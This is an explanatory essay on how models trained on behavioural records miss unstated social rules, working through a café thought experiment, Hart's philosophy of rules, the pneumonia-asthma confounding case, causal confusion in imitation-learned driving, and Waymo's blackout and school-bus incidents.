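# Why learned models fail when an unwritten social rule is missing from the training data

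## How a rule can be missing from the data

An unwritten rule is a shared expectation, not stated in any document, about what people may or must do. For example, most train passengers don't read a stranger's messages over their shoulder, though no notice tells them not to. Machine-learning models that predict or copy human behaviour learn from records of what people did, such as which roads they drove, which patients they treated first and what they wrote. These records usually contain the behaviour a rule produces but not the rule itself. A model fitted to them can predict well for years, then go wrong when circumstances change and the rule would have made a difference.

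### The chair by the till

A café has twelve chairs, and customers never take the one by the till. Someone logs how many chairs are free at each visit and which one the customer picks. They log visits only in quiet hours, when several other chairs are always free. A model fitted to this log predicts that the chair by the till will stay empty, and over 10,000 visits it does.

Suppose a model learns from a log of a café's quiet hours, during which one chair always stays empty. People may avoid the chair because they all know it is the owner's, or because it is in a draught. Both explanations fit every hour in the log, but they lead to different predictions for the first busy day, when a newcomer finds only that chair free. The newcomer will stand or leave if the chair is the owner's, but will take it if the only problem is the draught. The model will predict one or the other, but the log contains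 no evidence for that prediction over its opposite.

The *generating process* is whatever produces the data, including the rules, motives and circumstances behind people's behaviour. In the café, it includes the customers' tastes, the owner's claim to the chair, and the habit of logging only quiet hours. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the records come from, with their frequencies. Its *support* is the set of situations and actions that occur in it with non-zero probability. A full room and the act of sitting by the till are both outside the support of the café log. Situations that the training distribution contains rarely or never, such as the wet Saturday, are *out-of-distribution*. A rule is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The owner's claim to the chair isn't identifiable from records of quiet hours.

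### Why more of the same data does not help

The likelihood of a process is the probability it gives to the records that somebody actually collected. For a log of n visits, with situations s and actions a, it is a product with one factor per visit:

P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ)

Suppose two processes give the same frequency to every situation in the support and the same probability to every action in those situations. Then every term in the likelihood is the same under both, so the two likelihoods are equal for any number of visits. Their ratio, called the Bayes factor, is exactly 1. *Replication of null results* describes a factor near 1 as an absence of evidence for either side. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by this factor, so a person who began at even odds between the owner and the draught is still at even odds after 10,000 visits.

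Exact agreement between two processes is an idealisation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for processes that differ slightly. Suppose they differ by a typical amount ε over the training range, and each of n measurements carries random noise of size σ. Then no test can guarantee to pick the right process with probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If ε is zero, this limit is one half, whatever n is. If ε is a thousandth of σ, 10,000 measurements raise the limit to about 52% and a million raise it to about 69%, so more data helps, but very slowly. The bound also applies to the usual safeguard of testing a model on records held back from training, because those records come from the same range.

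Aguilar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two curves. Between −π and π, the sine wave and a certain polynomial of degree nine differ by at most about 1%. By 3π, the sine is back at zero and the polynomial has reached nearly 800. They trained a small neural network on the sine between −π and π, where its error was 0.3%. From π to 3π, its error was 155.9%. The demonstration had no noise, so an ideal learner could have told the curves apart, but the network still extrapolated badly. When the same network received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% on both stretches. It did better with no better evidence because it had a suitable *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The researchers had chosen a bias that happened to suit a repeating curve.

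A learner may be unable to identify the right rule from its training data even when it has only three candidates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider rules that answer yes or no in each of infinitely many situations. Among any three such rules, at least two must give the same answer in each situation, so some pair agrees in infinitely many situations. A training set of any size could consist entirely of situations where that pair agrees, and no learner could tell from it which of the two is correct. Whether a learner can choose correctly among three candidates therefore depends on which situations it sees first.

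Their comparison with prediction is also useful here. Suppose the correct answer is "no" in every situation except one. A learner that always answers "no" until it meets the exception makes only one mistake, but before then it has no information about where the exception is. A model can therefore have a near-perfect record without having learned anything about the one case that matters. The café model is in roughly this position.

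### When an empty chair is evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that 10,000 visits teach nothing about the rule. They can teach a lot, given one further fact.

Suppose that, without any rule, 1 customer in 1,000 would take the chair by the till even when others are free. The probability that 10,000 customers in a row leave it empty is then 0.999 to the power 10,000, or 0.000045. Under a rule that everybody keeps, the probability is 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of the rule is about 22,000, which is enough to overcome most doubts. If the chair is so unappealing that only 1 customer in 100,000 would take it without a rule, the probability of 10,000 visits without a case rises to 0.905. The Bayes factor is then about 1.1, and the log is very weak evidence for a rule.

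Both calculations use the same log. They differ in what they assume people would do if there were no rule, and the log has no information on that because whatever governs the chair was in force the whole time. *Missing data as data* gives a rule of thumb for this limit. If an event never occurs in n observations, the interval from 0 to 3/n is a 95% confidence interval for its rate. For the café, this is 0 to 3 in 10,000. The interval excludes a mild dislike of the chair, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but includes a strong one, at 1 in 100,000. So the data from the quiet hours can eliminate the theory that customers are nearly indifferent to the chair, but not the theory that they detest it, which is one of the two theories that make different predictions for Saturday.

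People make this kind of inference all the time, and they check the missing assumption when they can. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and concludes there are none, then wonders about a blocked nose and sniffs a mandarin to make sure. The equivalent check for the café would be to look at a second café, where a chair in a similar spot isn't anyone's regular seat. If customers there sometimes sit by the till, the empty chair in the first café is evidence of a rule. Formal methods for inferring prohibitions from what people avoid also need a model of what those people would otherwise have done.

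### Where the rule drops out

The café data has two gaps, since it contains no examples of someone breaking the rule and none of a full room. Two other gaps are common in real data. Distinguishing all four is useful because each needs different evidence to fill it.

When everyone follows a rule, the forbidden act never happens, however common the situation is. There are therefore no *sanctions*, meaning social responses to a violation such as a rebuke, a refusal or exclusion. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) models group rules in which would-be violators can see in advance whether a bystander would punish them, and comply if so. The system depends on enforcement, but no punishment ever takes place for an observer to record.

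A real example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned to make arrows by watching them might reasonably drop the smoke and the dark feathers as useless, which would break a rule. The reaction to one man who makes his arrows differently is better evidence of the rule than any number of correctly made arrows. His are far too long, and he decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he alone does not socialise with the rest of the village.

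Sometimes someone breaks a rule and others respond, but the record has no place for either. For example, a tourist sits down by the till, the barista murmurs something, the tourist moves to the window, and the log shows only a customer at the window. This is probably the simplest gap to close, since one more column would do it, though the column might be hard to fill in. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people mostly enforce norms through faint signals such as silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, which often don't indicate which rule somebody broke.

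Other rules are too obvious to state, so they are missing from data that people write, as opposed to data collected by watching them. A café reviewer describes the coffee and the service but doesn't mention leaving the owner's chair alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe many norms as largely invisible to the people who live by them, who take them for granted. More reviews by regulars therefore won't help much. These rules are more likely to appear in texts by, for or about people who didn't already know them, such as advice to immigrants, complaints about new flatmates, and a parent's answers to a five-year-old.

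The remaining gap is the full room, which would trigger the rule but never occurs. This gap can exist even when the data contains every part of the situation. Suppose the log also covered a second branch that is often full, where a hired manager runs things and no chair belongs to anyone. The data would then contain full rooms and an owner, but never a full room with an owner in it. *SEDGE* (2026), a paper on generating data for new combinations of conditions, proves that for a process of this type, the outcome under two conditions together is in general not identifiable from data in which they only occur separately.

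A model can also fail to learn a rule when the situation that triggers it is very rare in the data rather than absent. *Position* (2024) argues that statistical generalisation is not enough to understand language models. It shows that two models can be almost indistinguishable on the training distribution, even with infinite data, and still behave very differently on sequences of tiny probability. These rare cases contribute so little to the average training loss that getting them wrong barely raises it.

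Aguilar and colleagues show that observations from a narrow strip just outside the training range can distinguish two processes, provided the processes diverge quickly enough there. In the café, these observations would come from mornings when it is nearly full. If customers avoid the empty chair because of the draught, a few should start taking it once the only alternative is to squeeze in beside a stranger, but if they avoid it because it is the owner's, they should still leave it empty.

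### The observer at the traffic light

So far a rule has meant something that changes behaviour in a full room, but a strong dislike can do that too. The best-known account of what makes something a rule comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compares a group whose members all go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group in which men bare their heads in church. An outsider would see regular behaviour in both. In the church, though, a man who keeps his hat on is criticised, and people generally accept that his lapse justifies the criticism. At least some members also regard baring the head as a standard for everybody, whereas each cinema-goer may simply be doing as he likes.

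All of this concerns how people treat a deviation. The café log contains no deviations, so it can't show whether the pattern is due to an owner or a draught.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart imagines an observer with much better data, who watches a group from outside and records both its regular behaviour and the hostile reactions to departures from it. Hart concedes that this observer could predict the reactions fairly well and might even live among the group without getting into trouble. But he compares the observer to someone who has watched a traffic signal for a while and can say only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. This person treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain, whereas the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping.

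Hart objects that this observer misses a whole dimension of social life, even though the observer's predictions would be fine on an ordinary street. Missing it arguably leads to a wrong prediction when the signal sticks at red for ten minutes at three in the morning. A driver who treats the red light as a reason to stop can ask what the rule is for and whether it still binds with nobody else on the road, while the observer knows only how often drivers stop at working signals.

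Language models have one advantage over this observer. Hart holds that people express their acceptance of a rule in words, through criticism and talk of "ought" and "must", and a great deal of text consists of such language. It seems to be enough for models to recover many unwritten rules, as the finding in the title of *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) suggests. But a model that can predict what people would call appropriate may still not act on it. *NormAct* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into plans for a robot or other physical agent. These planners complied with unspoken norms more often after a cue that named only the general category of norm, and more often still after a specific cue. So in some of the failures, the planner could act on the rule but didn't do so without a cue, which means the rule wasn't missing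 from the training data.

### Whether there is a rule to miss

A more radical view is that the hidden rules don't exist. David R. MacIver (2017) argues this in the blog post *There are no hidden rules*, written for people who feel that everyone around them knows a secret rule book. MacIver thinks their confusion is real but the rule book is an illusion. Prescriptive rules are explicit and enforced, and anyone who breaks one is at fault. Descriptive rules only summarise what people do, so if someone's behaviour doesn't fit, the fault is in the rule. Office small talk has no secret prescriptive rules, only a rough consensus that differs from person to person and a lot of context about who wants what and who has the power to object. When asked for the rule, people give a flattering version, such as "lying is wrong", which then needs endless exceptions for things like white lies and talking up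 your own performance. If that is right, a model trained on behaviour has missed this inconsistent consensus and its context rather than a rule.

Some of this seems correct, but the conclusion depends on requiring that a prescriptive rule be explicit. Without that requirement, MacIver's own test, who is at fault when the pattern breaks, gives the opposite result in many cases. For example, when a tourist sits in the owner's chair, the regulars blame the tourist instead of changing their beliefs about whose chair it is.

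A rule can have endless exceptions and still exist. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart gives the example of someone who has promised to visit a friend and then finds that going would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. Everyone accepts the excuse, and nobody infers that promises are never binding. As Hart puts it, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Holton explains how this is possible in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. A counterexample refutes a generalisation, but calling something an exception concedes that there is a rule. On Holton's account, every moral rule carries an unstated condition that no further principle or fact overrides it in the case at hand. "Killing is wrong" therefore applies unless something like self-defence overrides it, and no one has to list all the possible overriding considerations in advance.

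Allowing for exceptions preserves the rule but makes it harder to learn. Staff may know that nobody sits in the owner's chair, but if a customer faints, they will put the customer there and the owner will approve. Even a model that had learned "nobody sits there" would get this case wrong. If nobody can list the exceptions in advance, no dataset will contain them all.

MacIver also observes that people asked for a rule have to work it out on the spot from what they remember seeing. Hart would agree that people often follow rules without thinking. An adult who moves a chess piece correctly may not have the rule in mind. But unlike a baby who pushes the piece to the same square, the adult would justify the move by the rule if challenged, and would criticise others for breaking it. A record of moves doesn't include these dispositions.

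Part of the objection holds. Hart grants that people who make a rule have not settled the cases they never imagined. A town that bans vehicles from a park has decided to keep out cars and buses, but it hasn't decided whether to keep out a child's electric toy car until one turns up. The wet Saturday could be a similar case. Perhaps the owner is away, the room is full, and none of the regulars has ever had to consider whether the chair is off limits then. If so, there is no fact about the rule for the model to miss, even if it understood the café perfectly up to Friday night. The regulars will have to decide, and they may not agree.

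## A pneumonia model that read asthma as a sign of low risk

A real case from American hospitals has a similar structure to the invented café example. Doctors gave pneumonia patients with asthma special care that wasn't in the records, and models trained on those records learned to predict that these patients were at low risk.

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a project centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable for people with a mild case. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray results and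 asthma, and whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

All eight models did well. Of the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, and the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which compares the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. On the 14,199 patients their lead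 was only about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to try on patients, because a less accurate model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

### The rule and its likely cause

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a person can read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that proposed many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", and another that chose the subset whose mistakes carried the lowest penalty. The researchers could set the penalty for a death among "low risk" patients at up to 80 times the penalty for a false alarm. According to Caruana and colleagues, this method learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

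No doctor would expect asthma to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues attribute the result to how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Those who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The 46 findings included asthma but not intensive care, so the models learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The heavy penalty for missed deaths was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't help here, because most of the deaths that would have triggered it hadn't happened.

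This explanation is plausible, though Caruana and colleagues state it without showing any intensive-care records. Asthma could also look protective in the records because people with asthma seek help sooner when their breathing gets worse, or because doctors admit them with milder pneumonia than they would other patients. The danger of sending these patients home would depend on which explanation is right.

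### What the records leave open

An invented example shows how much the missing practice can matter. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients and, for simplicity, that patients given ordinary care face the same risk at home as on a ward.

| Patients (all figures invented) | Risk of death with ordinary care | Risk of death with intensive care | Care they received | Deaths in the records |
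|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 20% | 6% | Intensive | 60 (6%) |
| 9,000 without asthma | 10% | 5% | Ordinary | 900 (10%) |

A model trained on these records predicts a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Both predictions are correct as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. If the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, all 1,000 asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die instead of 60.

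The records contain only two of the four risks in the table. If intensive care made no difference to asthma patients, their risk with ordinary care would also be 6%. The hospital would then have the same records, and sending these patients home would cause no deaths. As with the owner and the draught, the records fit both possibilities. The effects of asthma and intensive care are *confounded*, meaning the data contains them only in combination.

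Such a model estimates what van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the risk "under current care", which is how likely a patient is to die if doctors go on treating similar patients as they did in the past. The Pittsburgh project needed to know how likely the patient was to die if treated at home. More generally, a relation fitted under one policy can fail under another.

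The researchers knew they were taking a risk of this kind. Both Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues point out that their database contained only inpatients. To use it for decisions about home treatment, they had to assume that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. They published this warning before anyone used a model, but they couldn't tell from the assumption alone which patients it was false for.

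### Why testing missed the error and a reader caught it

The test patients came from the same hospitals and the same period as the training patients, so any special care for asthma affected both groups, and the asthma rule improved the test results. In the invented example, a model that predicted a 20% risk for asthma patients would be right about patients treated at home but would look badly wrong on the held-out records, where only 6% died. Testing the model at another hospital wouldn't help if doctors there treated asthma the same way. A larger database wouldn't help either. Cooper and colleagues found that the neural network's error hardly fell after about 3,000 training cases.

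Any doctor would have admitted certain severely ill patients, so the data couldn't show how they would have fared at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital could have filled this gap, but Cooper and colleagues rejected such an experiment as unethical because it would have sent some of these patients home.

Someone caught the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. The researchers then reasoned that if the rule-based model had picked up the pattern, the neural networks surely had too. Cooper and colleagues' network had about 600 weights, and nobody could check by inspecting them. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the researchers could have repaired a network's treatment of asthma, but the researchers were worried about similar errors that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more aggressive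 care, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, a person could find the weight and change it.

Readability has limits, however. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of model to the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each finding and a few terms for pairs of findings, so a doctor can look at each part. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again rated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

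Asthma was an easy case because doctors have a firm opinion about its risk. The same model's risk curve for age jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model. Readers have no strong expectation to check the jump against, so seeing the curve doesn't tell them which explanation is right.

### Why deleting the asthma column may not be enough

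The obvious repair is to remove asthma from the data and retrain the model. This seems to work at first in the invented example. The model has no other information to distinguish patients, so it gives them all the average risk of 9.6%. That is above the 8% cutoff, so the asthma patients stay in hospital.

But real records contain other signs of asthma. Suppose doctors noted wheezing in 800 of the 1,000 asthma patients and in 450 of the 9,000 others, and that wheezing itself does not affect the risk. Of these 1,250 patients, 93 died (48 with asthma and 45 without), or 7.4%. A model trained without the asthma field would therefore put everyone who wheezes below the cutoff, and 800 asthma patients would again be sent home.

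The Pittsburgh data included wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining the model will change the terms for correlated features. They don't report retraining the model without asthma, so it isn't clear how much of asthma's effect the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease would have absorbed.

Editing the asthma term by hand, without retraining, avoids creating new stand-ins for asthma. But setting the term to zero only stops the model from lowering its risk estimate for patients with asthma. To account for the danger asthma adds, someone has to choose a positive number, and it can't be estimated from the records. In the invented example, the 20% would have to come from a doctor's knowledge or from other data.

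### When the model changes the treatment

The project never used its neural networks on patients, so the case involves no known deaths. It shows that an accurate model can contain a dangerous pattern, but a single retrospective study can't show how often this happens or how much harm it would cause. Recent work on clinical prediction models suggests that the underlying problem is common and continues after a hospital starts using the model.

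Hospitals can't always solve this problem by recording the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that included treatment and was still misleading. Researchers in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to predict heart disease and strokes. For one combination of findings, their model predicts a five-year risk of 11% for a woman on blood-pressure medication and 8% for a woman who isn't. This doesn't mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and which the model didn't include.

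Van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk under each available treatment. Outside randomised trials, this requires data on whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, as well as some comparable patients who received each treatment. Adding a column for intensive care wouldn't solve the problem in the invented example, because every asthma patient there received it.

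Treatment records can also make a model look more useful than it is. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. The model's modest success may therefore have depended on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis, although the two figures cover different sets of predictions and aren't strictly comparable. An updated version's AUC fell by only about 0.02 in a similar check, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

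When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it can change the outcomes used to judge the model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature. They show that if everyone used to get an effective treatment and the hospital withdraws it from patients the model rates as low-risk, AUC falls. In the invented example, the asthma patients now die at twice the rate of the patients ranked as higher-risk. Monitoring AUC would therefore detect the pneumonia model's error, but only after these patients had died.

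AUC also falls when a model helps patients. If doctors begin giving high-risk patients a treatment that nobody received before, many of those patients survive and the model seems to have been wrong about them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model based on health records. The model appeared to perform worse the more often doctors treated the patients it flagged and the better the treatment worked, though its real accuracy hadn't changed. Their proposed correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps, which the pneumonia records could not provide for asthma.

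In other cases a harmful model looks accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to zero. The hospital's cutoff affected the recorded outcomes, as intensive care did in the pneumonia data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence their own outcomes, cites medical evidence of self-fulfilling prophecies in real decisions about resuscitation.

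Because accuracy can rise or fall, van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to measure whether patients do better. They think the best test is to give the model to some caregivers chosen at random and not to others, then compare how their patients fare. Cooper and colleagues suggested much the same trial for their pneumonia models in 1997.

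## Driving systems trained on competent drivers

A driving system acts directly, whereas a pneumonia model affects patients only if a hospital acts on its predictions. Each action the driving system takes changes the situation it faces next. If it steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from that position.

*Imitation learning* means training a system to copy what experts did in recorded situations. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, developers record what a driver saw and did many times a second, then fit a model that predicts the action from the view. They prefer to record competent drivers, who seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few near-crashes and few examples of recovering from a skid or a drift towards the kerb.

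The recordings also contain little about what happens to people who break the customs of the road. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes driving as a social behaviour. Drivers wave each other ahead at stop signs, hint at a merge by driving along the edge of their lane, and look at faces to judge what others intend. Other drivers may honk at someone who pushes in out of turn, but they rarely honk at a considerate driver, and a log of speeds and steering angles would not record the horn anyway.

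### How small errors compound

Suppose a trained system chooses the wrong action in 1% of the situations that expert drivers get into, and a trip has 100 steps. The system can make far more than the one mistake per trip that this rate suggests. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why, using an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. After the first wrong action, the car may be somewhere no expert went. The 1% figure describes only the experts' situations, so it doesn't apply there, and the system may keep making mistakes until the trip ends.

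The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Call the error rate e and the number of steps T, and suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations an expert would meet on one trip, the expected number of wrong actions is Te. Each of them can spoil at most T steps. The expected cost added by imperfect copying is therefore at most

T × Te = T²e

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the highest total possible on a trip of 100 steps, so it rules nothing out. The worst case is possible because 1% is an average. A system that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if it were still on the expert's route, has an error rate of 1%, yet it may never get back on course. If the risk is instead 1% at every step and the car never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a system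 predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. A second error can cancel the first in that example, but their formula still gives about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

An algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is meant to teach a system to recover from its mistakes. An expert drives first, and developers train the system on the recordings. Then the system drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the training data, retrain the system, and repeat. The data then includes the system's mistakes and how the expert would correct them.

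With DAgger, the bound on the added cost becomes uTe plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the main term for the same e and T is 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs a few steps to get the car back on course and one mistake can add 5 to the cost, the main term is 5. If one mistake can put the car in a canal, u is close to T and the bound is about as large as before.

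The comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it is, because e has a different meaning in each bound. In the second bound, e is the error rate in situations that the half-trained systems reached, which are messier than the expert's and may be harder to learn. The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any situation, a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a mathematical condition on the training loss (strong convexity) that neural networks generally don't meet.

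In DAgger, a person labels the correct action for situations the system reaches while driving. This adds the examples of recovering from mistakes that are missing from competent drivers' data. It helps with an unwritten rule only if the system reaches a situation where the rule matters and the person labelling it knows the rule.

### A model that brakes when the brake light is on

Recordings of an expert driver can mislead a system even in situations the driver meets every day. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes their example of two models that learn from the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes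 on as soon as the driver brakes. The model given the unmasked image learns to brake only when the light is on.

This mistake can barely affect a model's measured accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the recordings contain 10,000 images and ten stops, each lasting 50 images. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one image at the start of each stop, when the driver brakes before the light comes on, and for one image at the end. That is 20 errors, or 0.2%. On the road, the light is off when the trip begins, so the model never brakes. Testing it on more recordings of the same kind would again show 99.8% accuracy.

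*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and turns on the light. In practice the hazard is often visible through the windscreen. The pneumonia records lacked the information about intensive care, but the driving data may contain the right explanation and the model may still learn an easier one.

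Masking the dashboard fixes the problem in this example, but someone has to know that the light is causing it. As with wheezing and asthma, other inputs can stand in for the one that developers remove. A car's own speed, for example, carries information about what the driver did a moment ago. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses an "inertia problem" in systems trained by simple imitation. A stationary car may not start moving, because stationary cars in the recordings are nearly always still stationary a moment later.

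De Haan and colleagues observed causal confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. To remedy it, they first train policies that correspond to different assumptions about which inputs cause the expert's actions. They then choose among these policies by letting the system act or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both ways of choosing rely on evidence from outside the original recordings. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* criticizes the method for complexity that grows exponentially with the number of features. With twenty inputs that might or might not be causes, there are about a million combinations.

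### Adding mistakes on purpose

Developers can also artificially create the situations that good drivers avoid. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving model on 30 million examples and found that imitation alone still couldn't handle complex situations, even though other software interpreted the sensor data and a controller carried out the model's plans.

The researchers added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving, which produced situations such as collisions and leaving the road. During training, they penalised the model for undesirable events and rewarded it for making progress. The model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Experiments that removed parts of the method suggested that each change was important.

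Penalties work well for collisions because developers can define a collision exactly. To penalise a breach of custom, someone has to know the custom and describe it in a form that a computer can check. Without such a penalty, a model that squeezed past a queue without hitting anyone might even score well for progress.

Driving researchers still use imitation. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), for example, treats other cars as further examples to copy. But developers now commonly combine imitation with practice in simulators, where a system can learn from the results of its own actions. Bansal and colleagues worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which now runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. According to Waymo's public documents, engineers design some of the cars' behaviour, other software predicts what road users intend to do, and a car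 can send a question to remote staff when its software is uncertain. A gap in the training data is therefore only one possible explanation when a robotaxi breaks a rule.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that a backlog of requests built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

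Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker who answers sends advice about the safest action but doesn't steer, and the car typically then goes ahead. Until then, the car usually stands still as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when uncertain. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but less so for many cars in a gridlocked city.

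California law includes the rule about dark signals, and Waymo had built it into the system, so the rule wasn't missing here. The failure came from the procedure for uncertain cases, which could handle only a limited number of cars at once. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

An unwritten practice may still have played a part. Drivers can easily take turns when four cars arrive at a junction and everyone can see who came first. When the junction is jammed, they nod and wave each other through, and in San Francisco police officers were directing traffic at some junctions. Waymo's account doesn't specify whether the dark lights, the other drivers or the police prompted the requests for confirmation. It also doesn't give the number of cars that got stuck, to compare with the 7,000 successful crossings. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, later argued that the company should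 be much more forthcoming about its incidents.

As a fix, Waymo planned to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. Human drivers get some of this information by seeing that the shop windows along a street are dark.

### Courtesy towards a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, clearly explains why.

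Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

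The law was written down, and the software must have taken account of it, because the cars stopped. In Holton's terms, a rule applies unless something overrides it, and the software wrongly let a sensible courtesy override the law. A human driver would probably find the mistake absurd, since the children getting off are the reason everyone has to wait.

Recordings of good drivers can't provide the kind of evidence found in the 12 citations. Each citation is a sanction that identifies the rule the car broke, which a honk usually doesn't do. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses.

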